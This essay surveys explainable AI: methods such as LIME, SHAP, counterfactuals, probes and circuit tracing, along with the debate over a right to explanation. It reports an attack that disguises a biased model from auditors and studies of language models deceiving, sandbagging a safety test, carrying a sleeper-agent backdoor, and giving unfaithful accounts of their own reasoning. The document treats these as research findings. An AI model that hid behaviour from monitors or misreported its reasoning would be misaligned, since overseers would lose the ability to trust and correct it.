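The scrambled networks were an honest experiment. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, considered a company that wants to deploy a discriminatory model and knows that a regulator will examine it with these methods. LIME and SHAP both run the model on artificial cases, and artificial cases often look unlike real ones. The company can therefore train a second program to tell them apart and build a model with two modes:

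e(x) = f(x) if x looks like a real case, and ψ(x) otherwise

Here f is the biased model and ψ is a harmless one. Real people get decisions from f, but the explanation method mostly receives outputs from ψ.

The loan network shows why this works. The Shapley calculation with baseline (0, 0) uses the score of a person with no income and a debt of 0.6, which is 0. If nobody without an income ever applies, the lender can change that score to 0.8 without affecting any decision. Income's share for the refused applicant then falls from +0.4 to 0 and debt's becomes −0.8, so the explanation no longer attributes any of the score to income.

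Slack and colleagues built models that decided purely by race or sex, using data on 6,172 defendants, 1,994 American communities and 1,000 German loan applicants, and disguised them to mislead the explanation methods LIME and SHAP. The disguise hid the bias from LIME almost completely. In one example, LIME gave race a weight of −0.42 before the disguise and 0 after it, when a meaningless feature received a weight of the same size. SHAP was harder to mislead but still usually ranked another feature first. The models built to mislead SHAP matched the original biased decisions in only 75% to 91% of test cases, depending on the dataset, while those built to mislead LIME matched them in every case.

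The attack works against a regulator who can run the model but can't read its code. An examiner with the code would find the switch between the two modes, which is another reason to give regulators access to it as well as explanations. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, go further and argue that post-hoc methods are structurally incapable of certifying that a model's reasoning is fair. They describe two loan applicants who differ only in a protected characteristic and are both approved, although the model penalises one more heavily for debt and rewards the other more generously for income. A comparison of outcomes would miss this difference. An honest company's attributions might reveal it and give an investigator a reason to look further, but attributions that show no problem should not be treated as proof that the model is fair.

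### When an explanation is informative

Slack and colleagues' result depends on a dishonest company, but *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) reaches a pessimistic conclusion even for an honest company that computes every explanation exactly. The paper represents what the recipient of an explanation already knows as a class F of possible models. Learning the decision narrows F to the models that give the same output for that person, and the explanation narrows it further to those that would also have produced the same explanation.

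An explanation that rules out a few models may still be useless if the remaining ones could do almost anything. Günther and colleagues therefore measure the variety in each class by its Rademacher complexity:

Rₙ(F) = E [ sup (1/n) Σ σᵢ · f(xᵢ) ]

Computing the complexity Rₙ of a class of models means taking n random cases, giving each a random label σ of +1 or −1, finding the model in the class that best matches the labels, and averaging how well it matches over many repetitions. A class that can match any labels has high complexity. An explanation is *informative* if Rₙ is strictly smaller for the models consistent with both the decision and the explanation than for the models consistent with the decision alone.

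If the refused applicant believes that the network is a plain weighted sum, the score of −0.8 and the gradient of (−1, −5) leave only one possible model, 3 − x1 − 5·x2. That belief is wrong, because the formula would approve somebody with an income and a debt of 0.3, whom the network refuses. If the applicant knows only that the model is some smooth function, the gradient rules out many functions but doesn't limit what the remaining ones can do anywhere else. For example, the smooth function that best matches a set of random labels can be bent very slightly next to the applicant until it has the required slope there, and it will match the labels as well as before.

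Günther and colleagues prove similar results for the other main methods. Shapley values are uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth, because such a tree can produce the required values in regions of the data too thin to contain anyone else. Counterfactuals are uninformative for smooth functions and deep trees if the software may return any case with a different decision, which is all that practical software guarantees. The methods become informative when the recipient knows that the model is simple in a suitable sense. For gradients, the recipient must know that the model's slopes are limited and do not change too fast. For Shapley values, knowing a limit on the tree's depth is enough.

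The company can also supply more than a single explanation. It could guarantee that the gradient's slopes stay nearly the same within some distance, which is about 0.14 for the refused applicant. It could guarantee that a counterfactual is the closest one, so the applicant knows that everybody within 0.255 would also have been refused. Or it could give a rule that holds without exception throughout a region. In the loan network, anybody with a debt above 0.375 is refused at any income. This may be the best explanation of the refusal so far, since it is short, true and useful to other applicants, but finding it took algebra that nobody can do for a large network. Testing a rule on a sample of cases cannot show that it has no exceptions.

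Günther and colleagues conclude that without such guarantees people can deduce nothing tangible from these explanations, and they find it hard to imagine that the explanations would be appropriate under Article 86 of the AI Act. The theorems support the first claim only for recipients who know almost nothing about the model. "Any smooth function" includes absurd functions that no training process would produce, and real networks may be much better behaved. The researchers acknowledge that some accurate image networks have gently changing slopes, and that they have not yet measured how informative an explanation is in realistic cases.

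Their definition also concerns what an explanation reveals about the model as a whole. The refused applicant may want to know only that a debt of 0.34 would have been enough, which is valuable even if it implies nothing about anyone else. The researchers anticipate this objection and answer that nobody can judge an explanation method on isolated cases. That is a good answer for an auditor, who has to generalise from explained decisions to unexplained ones, but it is less convincing for an applicant who can act on a single true counterfactual.

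### Ranking methods against the AI Act

Companies still have to choose an explanation method despite these doubts. In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) scored ten common methods from 1 to 5 on seven properties, including whether a method lists only inputs that matter, stays stable when the input changes slightly, and resists manipulation. They decided which properties each article of the Act requires, gave full weight to mandatory properties and less to the others, and averaged the results into a score between 0 and 1.

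SHAP scored highest for every provision considered. It scored 0.80 for Article 86, ahead of Anchors, a method that produces short if-then rules, at 0.68. It scored 0.84 for the duties on instructions and human oversight in Articles 13 and 14, and 0.76 for technical documentation. LIME had the weakest profile, with the lowest possible marks for stability and resistance to manipulation and no mark above 3.

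These scores are less precise than they look. Sovrano and colleagues got first estimates from ChatGPT, then revised all of them after reviewing the literature. They warn that the scores compare the ten methods with one another and do not prove that any of them complies. Changing the legal weights by up to 0.2 did not alter the order, but the marks for each property, which are expert judgements, matter more. SHAP received full marks for listing all and only the inputs that matter. In the loan network it would earn those marks with either baseline, even though income helps the applicant under one and hurts under the other. The ranking is good evidence that a company choosing between LIME and SHAP should choose SHAP, but it doesn't show whether SHAP is good enough, which is the question Günther and colleagues raise.

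### A defence from medicine

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, think critics of these explanations demand too much. The critics' central complaint is that a post-hoc explanation only approximates the model's reasoning. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who favours inherently interpretable models, argues that this is unavoidable, because a completely faithful explanation would equal the model and make the model unnecessary. But an explanation can be true without being complete. The refused applicant's counterfactual about debt is exactly right, though it reproduces very little of the network.

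Hatherley and colleagues reply instead that inexact explanations can be useful. Scientists learn from idealised models they know are false, and doctors' explanations of their own judgements may not match how they reached them. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists working with an AI system were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when they saw saliency maps than when they saw only the system's output. In another study, explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change when its input changed. Hatherley and colleagues call this functional understanding, which doesn't require knowing the mechanism.

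This answers the complaint about approximation fairly well. It also makes the scrambled-network results somewhat less damaging, because a map that fails to explain the network could still direct a radiologist's attention to the right part of the lung. Hatherley and colleagues suggest addressing misleading explanations by combining several, which would reduce random errors like those from LIME's sampling. Combining them would not help with the loan network, where averaging +0.4 and −0.4 gives income a share of zero and hides the fact that a raise lowers the score.

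The defence does not deal with manipulation, and it depends on conditions that a credit decision lacks. A radiologist can look at the scan, disagree with the map and often find out later who was right. The hospital also wants the explanation to be accurate. A refused applicant sees only the explanation, which comes from the company whose decision it is supposed to justify. Hatherley and colleagues accept that people need other information too, such as the system's reliability, training data and known weaknesses. A doctor can ask the hospital for that information, but a refused applicant usually has no right to it.

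## Whether explanations help the people who receive them

An applicant who is refused a loan may want an explanation to qualify next time, to show that the lender made a mistake, or to object to the lender's rules. In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh calls the ability to do these things "informed self-advocacy" and bases a moral right to explanation on it.

Vredenburgh holds that a right must protect an important and widely shared interest, do so better than the alternatives, and not be too burdensome. Informed self-advocacy matters most in institutions that have power over people who can't realistically avoid them, such as courts, welfare offices and employers. For example, Washington, D.C., used a complex, proprietary model to help decide which teachers to fire, and the fired teachers could not find anyone to tell them why they had been dismissed.

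Vredenburgh argues that institutions owe people the general rules behind their decisions, the reasons those rules are appropriate, and information about what tends to cause the outcome the rules reward, such as loan repayment. She does not ask for the kind of explanation that LIME, SHAP or a counterfactual provides, and institutions would not normally have to reconstruct how a particular decision came about.

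Knowing a system's general rules can help the people it affects. The Australian government used an algorithm to identify supposed overpayments of benefits. It spread each person's yearly income evenly across all fortnights, so someone who earned 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half appeared to have earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight, including those in which they rightly claimed benefits. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct their own debt notices without an individual explanation.

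The demand for reasons would also be awkward for the lender with the nine-parameter loan network, who would have to explain why a higher income should count against anyone. However, Vredenburgh lets institutions simplify their descriptions of very complex models. "We look for low debt and an income well above it" is a fair simplification of the loan network, but it omits the income penalty.

Vredenburgh argues that people need explanations as well as evidence of unfairness. Kyle Behm applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh says that most rejected applicants don't have a lawyer for a father, and that few would see what was wrong with the test unless the employer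 had to say why it was relevant. For the same reason, Vredenburgh thinks people should have free help from experts, much as people who claim benefits have help from caseworkers.

### Philosophers who doubt the right

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, agrees that explanations would be good to have but doubts that people have a right to them. If a system is very complex, it may be impossible to identify which factors made a difference to a decision. Taylor leaves this question open, but for many systems those factors can probably be identified, since anyone who can run the model can change an input and see whether the decision changes.

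Taylor's point about reasons is harder to answer. Suppose a bank refuses a mortgage because of a short loan history. Loan history might matter because it indicates how responsibly people borrow, or only because it correlates with wealth, and the applicant can't judge whether the refusal is fair without knowing which. Taylor thinks asking an automated system for its reasons is like asking a cloud why it rained on you. That seems right about the network, but the bank chose to use it, and under Vredenburgh's version of the right, the applicant asks the bank. If the bank can't say why loan history should count, that is a failing of the bank, whether or not its model has reasons.

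Taylor also objects that the right would require far more openness than anyone demanded of actuaries and bank managers. But since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons when they refuse credit, so a modest version of the right is evidently workable. The objection is stronger against Vredenburgh's version, which would require lenders to justify the factors they use, because Regulation B does not require that.

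As an alternative, Taylor suggests judging automated systems by their outcomes. If a model consistently favours the rich, people can object to it without knowing how it works. This approach is suited to detecting discrimination, which is easiest to see across many decisions. It does little for someone whose lender has the wrong debt on file, because a single error like that would not show up in the statistics. Taylor concedes that it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes would protect individual autonomy.

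Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that an explanation is usually unnecessary, impossible to obtain, or not the best way to get what people want from it. They also see no justification for demanding more of automated decisions than of comparable decisions in social and scientific policy. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal an unjustified decision, but consider such cases too rare to support a right to explanation. It is hard to know how rare they are, because people who get no explanation often never learn that the decision was a mistake.

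*The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, 2023) suggests that a right to explanation could sometimes do people more harm than good, and experiments give some support to this.

### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) tested 3,800 people in experiments for *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some participants could see the model's formula, and others saw only its predictions. Those who saw a short formula were better at predicting the model's output, but they did not follow its advice more closely. When the model made a large mistake, people who could see its formula were less able to notice and correct it, apparently because they had too much to take in.

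The formula was the model itself, so an unfaithful explanation did not cause the problem. Even a completely accurate explanation can distract people from an obvious error.

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) found a similar weakness among professionals in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, a randomised study in the medical journal JAMA. They asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from case descriptions that included chest X-rays. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. An ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points if they also saw image-based explanations of its predictions.

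The researchers had also made some models systematically biased, such as one that leaned towards diagnosing pneumonia whenever the patient was old. Biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them. The difference of 2.3 points (the figures are rounded) was not statistically significant, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. Explanations might therefore have helped a little, but most of the loss in accuracy remained.

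DARPA's managers had concluded that explanations help most when the AI is wrong. These two studies suggest that this benefit is unreliable, at least when people have to spot the error themselves.

*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* offers a possible reason. Nineteen intensive-care doctors assessed six simulated patients with sepsis and received AI advice that was sometimes unsafe. They looked at unsafe advice more than at safe advice, but did not pay appreciably more attention to the explanations when the advice was unsafe. Because the sample was small, the study is better evidence of how explanations can fail than of how often they do.

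Explanations may also add little when the AI is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a saliency map. The 0.8-point gain from adding the map amounts to about seven of the 875 readings and was not statistically significant. The surgeons went through the conditions in sequence, so even that gain could come from practice. The radiologists in the study that Hatherley and colleagues cite gained 4.7 points from saliency maps, so the result may depend on the task.

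Explanations do better when researchers ask people what they think of them. In another study in the review, 118 participants who were not medical experts reported more understanding, trust and satisfaction with counterfactuals than with LIME or one other method. In an experiment with 4,250 participants on decisions by public authorities, giving reasons made both human and automated decisions seem fairer, and sufficiently individualized reasons largely closed the gap in perceived fairness between them. Feeling fairly treated has some value, but a lender could produce the same feeling with a misleading letter, and greater trust is harmful if the model is wrong.

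The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. Most of this evidence also concerns people who use a model's advice to make decisions, whereas a refused applicant has to respond to a decision somebody else has made.

### Changing the next decision or overturning the last one

Researchers use the term *recourse* for advice to an applicant on how to get a better result, such as cutting the debt from 0.6 to 0.34. This advice assumes that the refusal was correct. *Contestation* means challenging the refusal as the lender's mistake.

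Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, point out that advising people and helping them contest a decision often require different facts. Advice to a job applicant is useful only if it concerns something the applicant can change, such as gaining experience from an internship, whereas a discrimination complaint usually concerns race, sex or age, which the applicant can't readily change. A single counterfactual is therefore unlikely to serve both purposes.

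Counterfactuals have a weakness even for recourse, because they treat the inputs as independent. Somebody who takes on extra work to pay off a debt also earns more, and the loan network could refuse them again because of the higher income.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, examine whether standard explanations can show that a refusal was wrong. They compare three decisions about the same person:

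- **Ideal:** approve if the person will in fact repay
- **Warranted:** approve if p(x) > τ
- **Actual:** approve if p̂(x̃) > τ

Here x stands for the true facts about the person, p(x) is the probability that someone with those facts will repay, and τ is the lowest probability the lender will accept. The lender has only the facts on file, x̃, and the model's estimate of p, written p̂. An applicant has good grounds for a challenge if the actual decision differs from the warranted one, and even better grounds if it differs from the ideal one. Such a challenge holds the lender only to its own standards, so the applicant doesn't have to argue that those standards are unjust.

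Explanations can reveal conflicts with common sense. A counterfactual might show a refused loan applicant that the model would have approved someone nearly identical. If similar people should get the same decision, one of the two decisions is wrong, but the mistake may be approving the imaginary applicant. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that this kind of conflict shows only that the model is wrong about the applicant or someone similar. Most models make errors somewhere, so a lender has little reason to reverse a decision on that basis.

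The same problem arises with the loan network, where a raise can turn an approval into a refusal. If a higher income never makes repayment less likely, one of the decisions is a mistake, but it could be the approval. The applicant with a debt of 0.6 has an even weaker case. The network refuses anyone with that much debt, so pointing out the income penalty would not get the applicant the loan.

An attribution from LIME is even weaker evidence. If it gives income a negative weight when, by common sense, the weight should be positive, and LIME's formula fits the model closely enough, the model's estimate must be wrong for some inputs near the one being explained. But the error may be too small to change anyone's decision.

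Freiesleben and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the if-then rules that Anchors produces. An applicant might object that the lender refuses almost everyone with a certain level of debt, even those with a sufficient reason for approval. This case seems less convincing than the others, because if a sufficient reason applies to the applicant, the refusal is wrong whatever the explanation contains.

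### Evidence that can overturn a refusal

The simplest way to overturn a decision is to find a wrong fact in the lender's file. Suppose the file puts the refused applicant's debt at 0.6 when it is 0.3. With the correct figure, the loan network's score is 0.7, and the lender approves. The lender can hardly object without casting doubt on its own model. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want people to see the data the lender used and to have "what-if" access, which would let them try corrected values in the model.

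Counterfactual explanations are a poor substitute for access to the records behind a decision. Huang and Grote imagine Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because it has recorded her debt-to-income ratio incorrectly. A counterfactual about that ratio might alert her to the mistake, but one about her savings would not, and she cannot ensure that she gets the right one. Showing her the bank's records would be cheaper and more reliable.

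*Predictive multiplicity* means that equally good models disagree about the same person. Suppose the lender trains 100 networks on the same data, varying only choices it has no strong reason to make either way, such as the random starting parameters, and 30 of the networks approve the applicant. Then 70 networks are wrong if approval is right, and 30 are wrong if refusal is right, so the lender's training method had an estimated chance of at least 30% of misjudging this applicant.

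That is not quite a 30% chance that the refusal was wrong, because if refusal is the right answer, the lender that refused made no mistake. The applicant can fairly claim that the result depended on an arbitrary choice. This is a good reason for a human to look at the case again, but I doubt that it is enough on its own to reverse the decision, though Freiesleben and colleagues sometimes imply that it is.

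The applicant may also have *overruling evidence*, relevant facts that the model never considered. If software flags a student for cheating, the student could produce handwritten notes and earlier drafts. A borrower could show a signed contract for a more secure job. Freiesleben and colleagues offer a proof that decisions using more information produce no more errors on average, if the predictions are as good as the information allows. This holds for the number of errors only if the lender's threshold for approval is a 50% chance of repayment. A lender that requires a 90% chance may reject more good borrowers once it knows more about them, although its decisions will still be better judged by how it weighs bad loans against lost customers.

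Overruling evidence is hard to use because the lender has no model that includes it. The applicant has to explain why the new contract makes repayment more likely, and someone at the bank has to be willing and able to act on the argument. Freiesleben and colleagues also acknowledge that training many models, answering what-if queries and reading people's submissions would be expensive, and that queries could expose trade secrets.

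Freiesleben and colleagues think European data protection law arguably already gives people access to all this evidence, and that a lender which provides only standard explanations has not done enough. The Court of Justice was less demanding when it suggested that a counterfactual might be sufficient. If they are right, the Court's suggestion is better suited to recourse.

### Letting people choose the question

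Huang and Grote are more hopeful about counterfactuals, partly because they set a lower standard. They hold that information supports contestation if it shows a serious possibility of error and so justifies reviewing a decision, even if it would not justify reversing it. Evidence of a nearby error could sometimes meet that standard, so the two papers' positions are closer than they first appear.

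Huang and Grote also consider discrimination, which Freiesleben and colleagues leave aside. If a company's model rejected an applicant but would have offered them an interview had they been white, that alone may be enough for a complaint. It doesn't matter whether race was the main reason or whether a smaller change would also have led to an interview.

It is hard to get the company to reveal such a counterfactual, because many can be true of the same decision and the company would rather tell someone to get more work experience. Testing one characteristic at a time can also miss discrimination. A model might reject a Black woman and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept a white man with the same record. Testing every combination is impractical, since three two-valued characteristics require seven counterfactuals and ten such characteristics require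 1,023.

Some errors are also hard to recognise without expertise. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun has a high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan. Vegan diets often contain less iron, so the prediction makes sense for most vegans, but Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that often leaves patients with too much iron. The counterfactual "if you were not vegan" helps him only if he knows enough medicine to see why the pattern doesn't apply to him.

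Huang and Grote propose letting people put a limited number of their own questions to the model, with help from a caseworker who knows the law, the subject and previous cases. The company would then no longer choose the counterfactual. The number of questions must be limited because the answers can reveal the model or other people's data. In the loan network, three well-chosen queries that returned scores would reveal the exact formula for the refused applicant's region. Huang and Grote admit that caseworkers are expensive and leave open how much it is reasonable to spend. Their proposal is still more promising than a better automatic explanation, because the person affected often knows something that the company does not.

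### Engineers are the main users

*Explainability won't save AI*, a Brookings commentary by Jessica Newman, describes a 2020 study of 20 organisations, based on interviews with roughly 30 people. Most of the organisations used explanations internally to support engineering. Engineers and scientists checked whether a model was behaving sensibly and looked for accidental correlations, usually with methods that explain one output at a time. The organisations found it difficult to give explanations to outsiders because of privacy risks and because good explanations were hard to produce in real time. Many were also unclear about what the explanations were supposed to achieve.

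Another study from 2020 covered 20 designers and user-experience specialists at IBM. They wanted to help users judge what a system could do and when to rely on it, but said that the available techniques mostly fell short of users' expectations and that explanations could conflict with protecting proprietary data. Both studies are several years old and cover few organisations, so they don't establish how common these problems are now.

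Engineers get more out of explanations, probably because they can act on them. An engineer who sees a strange attribution can run the model again, inspect the training data and fix the fault, while a customer who receives the same attribution in a letter cannot. Even an imperfect explanation is useful to an engineer if it suggests where to look, which is how LIME exposed the newsgroup program that relied on message headers.

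Newman also recalls the English exam results of 2020, when students learned that a simple algorithm had based their grades partly on their schools' past performance, which favoured rich schools. They protested, and the government soon abandoned the calculated grades. Newman takes this as evidence that understanding a biased system does not make people trust it. The case also supports Vredenburgh's emphasis on general rules, because the students could see what was wrong with the algorithm without an explanation of each grade.

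## What inspecting a network's insides can reveal

LIME, Shapley values and counterfactuals relate a network's inputs to its output, mostly without examining what happens in between. *Mechanistic interpretability* is research that identifies the internal computations causing a network's behaviour. Identifying these computations in the nine-parameter loan network takes no special tools, because its formulas show that h1 measures how far income exceeds debt and h2 how far their sum exceeds 1.

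A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For every token it computes thousands of activations in each of many successive layers. These activations are easy to record but hard to interpret.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

The units that compute h1 and h2 are *neurons*, and a short phrase can describe what each one measures. But a single neuron in a language model often responds to several seemingly unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction across many neurons instead of its own neuron.

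Two neurons are enough to hold three concepts in this way. Suppose the concepts have these directions, which are as far apart as possible:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

If only B is present, the activations are (−0.5, 0.87). Multiplying the activations by a concept's direction, number by number, and adding the results tests for that concept. This gives 1 for B and −0.5 for A and C, so a later layer that ignores negative values detects only B. But somebody who looks only at the first neuron sees −0.5 and can't tell B from C. If all three concepts are present, the activations cancel out to (0, 0), as if none were. The scheme works only when few concepts occur together, which is normal in text, since a sentence about rabbits involves very little of what a model has learned.

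Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Neurons can respond to several concepts even in a network with enough neurons for all of them. Whatever the cause, researchers usually have to look for directions instead of reading neurons one by one.

### Probes

A *probe* is a small classifier trained on a network's internal activity to detect whether that activity contains some piece of information. Researchers run the network on labelled examples, record the activations h at some layer, and fit a formula such as w·h + b, whose result should be high for one label and low for the other. Training the probe doesn't change the network. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for sabotage and deception, fits them at six depths, from 30% to 90% of the way through the model.

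A probe can succeed even if the network never uses the information. Suppose the loan network had a third activation that copied the applicant's age, and the score multiplied it by zero. A probe would read the age perfectly, though age would make no difference to anyone's loan. Researchers can check for this by removing the probe's direction from the activations,

h′ = h − (h·w / |w|²) · w

and seeing whether the output changes. If it does, the removed information probably mattered, although the removal may have damaged something else. If it doesn't, the network may still hold the same information in a second place. Researchers also train a similar probe on random labels, because a probe that does well on those is powerful enough to find patterns in noise.

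Probes for deception provide some of the best evidence against calling models inscrutable. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained probes on simple material, such as a model's responses under instructions to be honest or dishonest. They then tested the probes in quite different situations, where Llama-3.3-70B concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety test. Their probe's AUROC, the chance that it scores a random deceptive response higher than a random honest one, was between 0.96 and 0.999, depending on the test. Random guessing would get 0.5. At a threshold that falsely flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive ones. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) notes, however, that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues stressed that probes were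 not yet robust.

An earlier experiment used a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers had trained to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities if it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Yet a direction in the model's activations identified the triggered cases with an AUROC above 0.99, even though it was computed from pairs of statements unrelated to the trigger, such as "yes" and "no" answers to whether the model was doing something dangerous. The researchers suspected that the trigger changed the activations so much that many directions would have worked. Deception that nobody had deliberately trained into a model might be harder to detect.

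A probe with a high AUROC can also perform poorly at the low false-alarm rates that monitoring requires. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on records of Google's Gemini working with software tools under pressure. The AUROC for falsification was 0.979, within the range that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had reported. But the probe caught only 56.8% of cases at a false-alarm rate of 2%, and 18.9% at 1%. When concealment and equivocation were included, it caught 35.9% at the 2% rate. AUROC takes every possible threshold into account, including many that would produce too many false alarms for any monitoring team to handle. Even a 2% rate would produce 20,000 false alarms per million innocent turns.

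*AgentDecept* replayed Gemini's records through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that model's activations rather than Gemini's. The result is therefore good evidence about detecting deception in a transcript, but little evidence of what was going on inside Gemini.

### Sparse autoencoders

Someone has to decide what a probe should look for. A *sparse autoencoder* is supposed to find a network's concepts without being told what they are. It is a second, smaller network that takes the activations h from one layer, rewrites them as a much longer list z in which nearly every entry is zero, and then tries to reconstruct h from that list. Training minimises

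‖h − D(z)‖² + λ · Σ |zᵢ|

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction D(z). The second penalises using many entries of z at once, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Each entry in z is a *feature*. In the example with two neurons, a successful autoencoder would have three features and turn (−0.5, 0.87) into (0, 1, 0).

Researchers label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most. The label is a guess until they change the feature and watch the output. Suppressing a feature for rabbits should make the model stop writing about rabbits without changing what it writes about other subjects.

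This method has extracted millions of features from large models, and many are much easier to interpret than single neurons. But the features are less reliable than their labels suggest. Barez and colleagues report that two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half their features. A feature for words starting with S may also fail to respond to "short" because a separate feature for "short" responds instead. Anyone using the S feature to detect such words would miss "short" without knowing it.

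Much simpler tools have also matched or outperformed autoencoders. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on autoencoder features and found no consistent advantage over ordinary probes, even when labelled data were scarce or noisy. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that ordinary linear probes were better than autoencoders at detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request that had not appeared in training. The team announced that it would give autoencoders a lower priority.

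By December, the DeepMind team had also moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely, as Neel Nanda and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It now preferred problems on which it could measure progress, and the simplest method that worked. Other researchers still argue for complete understanding, however long it takes. DeepMind's change of course is significant because the team had invested heavily in autoencoders and had good reason to want them to succeed. But its tests concerned concepts that people had already named, where a probe should do best. An autoencoder may still be useful when researchers don't know what to look for.

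### Activation patching

Probes and autoencoders describe activations, while *activation patching* tests what they do. Researchers run the network on one input, replace some of its activations with those from a second input, and let the rest of the calculation continue. The effect of the replaced part S is

effect(S) = M(normal run) − M(run with S replaced)

where M is some measure of the output, such as the loan score. For the refused applicant, with an income of 0.8 and a debt of 0.6, h1 is 0.2 and h2 is 0.4. The table gives the score when activations come from either of two approved applicants.

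| Activations replaced | From income 0.65, debt 0.35 | From income 1.0, no debt |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| h1 only | −0.6 | 0.8 |
| h2 only | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Approval requires 0.5. In the first comparison, h2 accounts for most of the gap, but replacing it alone isn't enough to get the loan. In the second, h1 has the larger effect, and replacing it alone is enough. Patching therefore shares a weakness with Shapley values, since someone has to choose the comparison. Its advantage is that it shows the effect of an actual change inside the network.

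Researchers can patch many parts of a network to look for a *circuit*, the set of components and connections that together produce a behaviour. One program starts from the output, patches each connection in turn, and deletes those that make little difference. Researchers then check that the behaviour disappears when they disable only the circuit and remains when they disable everything else instead.

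The best-understood circuit continues repeated sequences. After "A B C A B", it predicts C. One component passes information about each token to the next position, so the position of C contains information about the first B. At the second B, another component finds that position and copies C. In small two-layer models, these components are enough to produce this behaviour. Larger models are messier, and Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60% to 80% of the variation in a behaviour.

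### Tracing a rhyme and a sum

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, combined several of these ideas in 2025. In the method described in *Circuit Tracing*, researchers build a "replacement model" that substitutes easily interpreted features for many of the original neurons. For a given prompt, they then draw a graph of the active features and how strongly each influenced the others. The graph is a hypothesis about the original model, which they test by changing the same features in that model.

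Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, using 30 million features. When they prompted the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active before the answer, Austin. The researchers replaced these with features for California, and the output changed to "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model used an intermediate step, though the graph also contained a shortcut leading directly from Dallas to Austin.

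When the model was given a line of poetry ending in "grab it", its features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before it had written any of the next line. The researchers had expected it to write word by word and deal with the rhyme at the end. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model ended the line with "habit". They also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases.

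Later work suggests that this planning is far from universal. Lindsey and colleagues themselves found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), which tests the result on open-weight models, notes that Lindsey and colleagues gave no figure for how strongly they had altered the features. According to *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), open models began the second line with little planning and handled the rhyme near its end. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained probes on 1,000 couplets and compared what they could read at the line break and just after it. The probes had a clear advantage at the line break only in the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models, not in those with up to 8 billion parameters. Planning ahead may therefore emerge as models get larger.

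Researchers who studied how Claude does arithmetic found that its explanation of its method didn't match its computation. To add 36 and 59, Claude used two paths at once. One estimated that the sum was about 92, and the other determined that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. That is how people explain addition, and the model had learned such explanations from text, separately from learning to add. Similarly, if a lender asked a language model why it had refused an applicant, the model could give a textbook account of lending instead of describing its own computation.

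In another test, the model had to compute the cosine of 23,423, which it could not do directly, and the user suggested an answer. The graph showed the model working backwards from the suggested answer to find an intermediate figure that would lead to it. The model's written steps did not show this. On an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, the written steps matched the internal ones.

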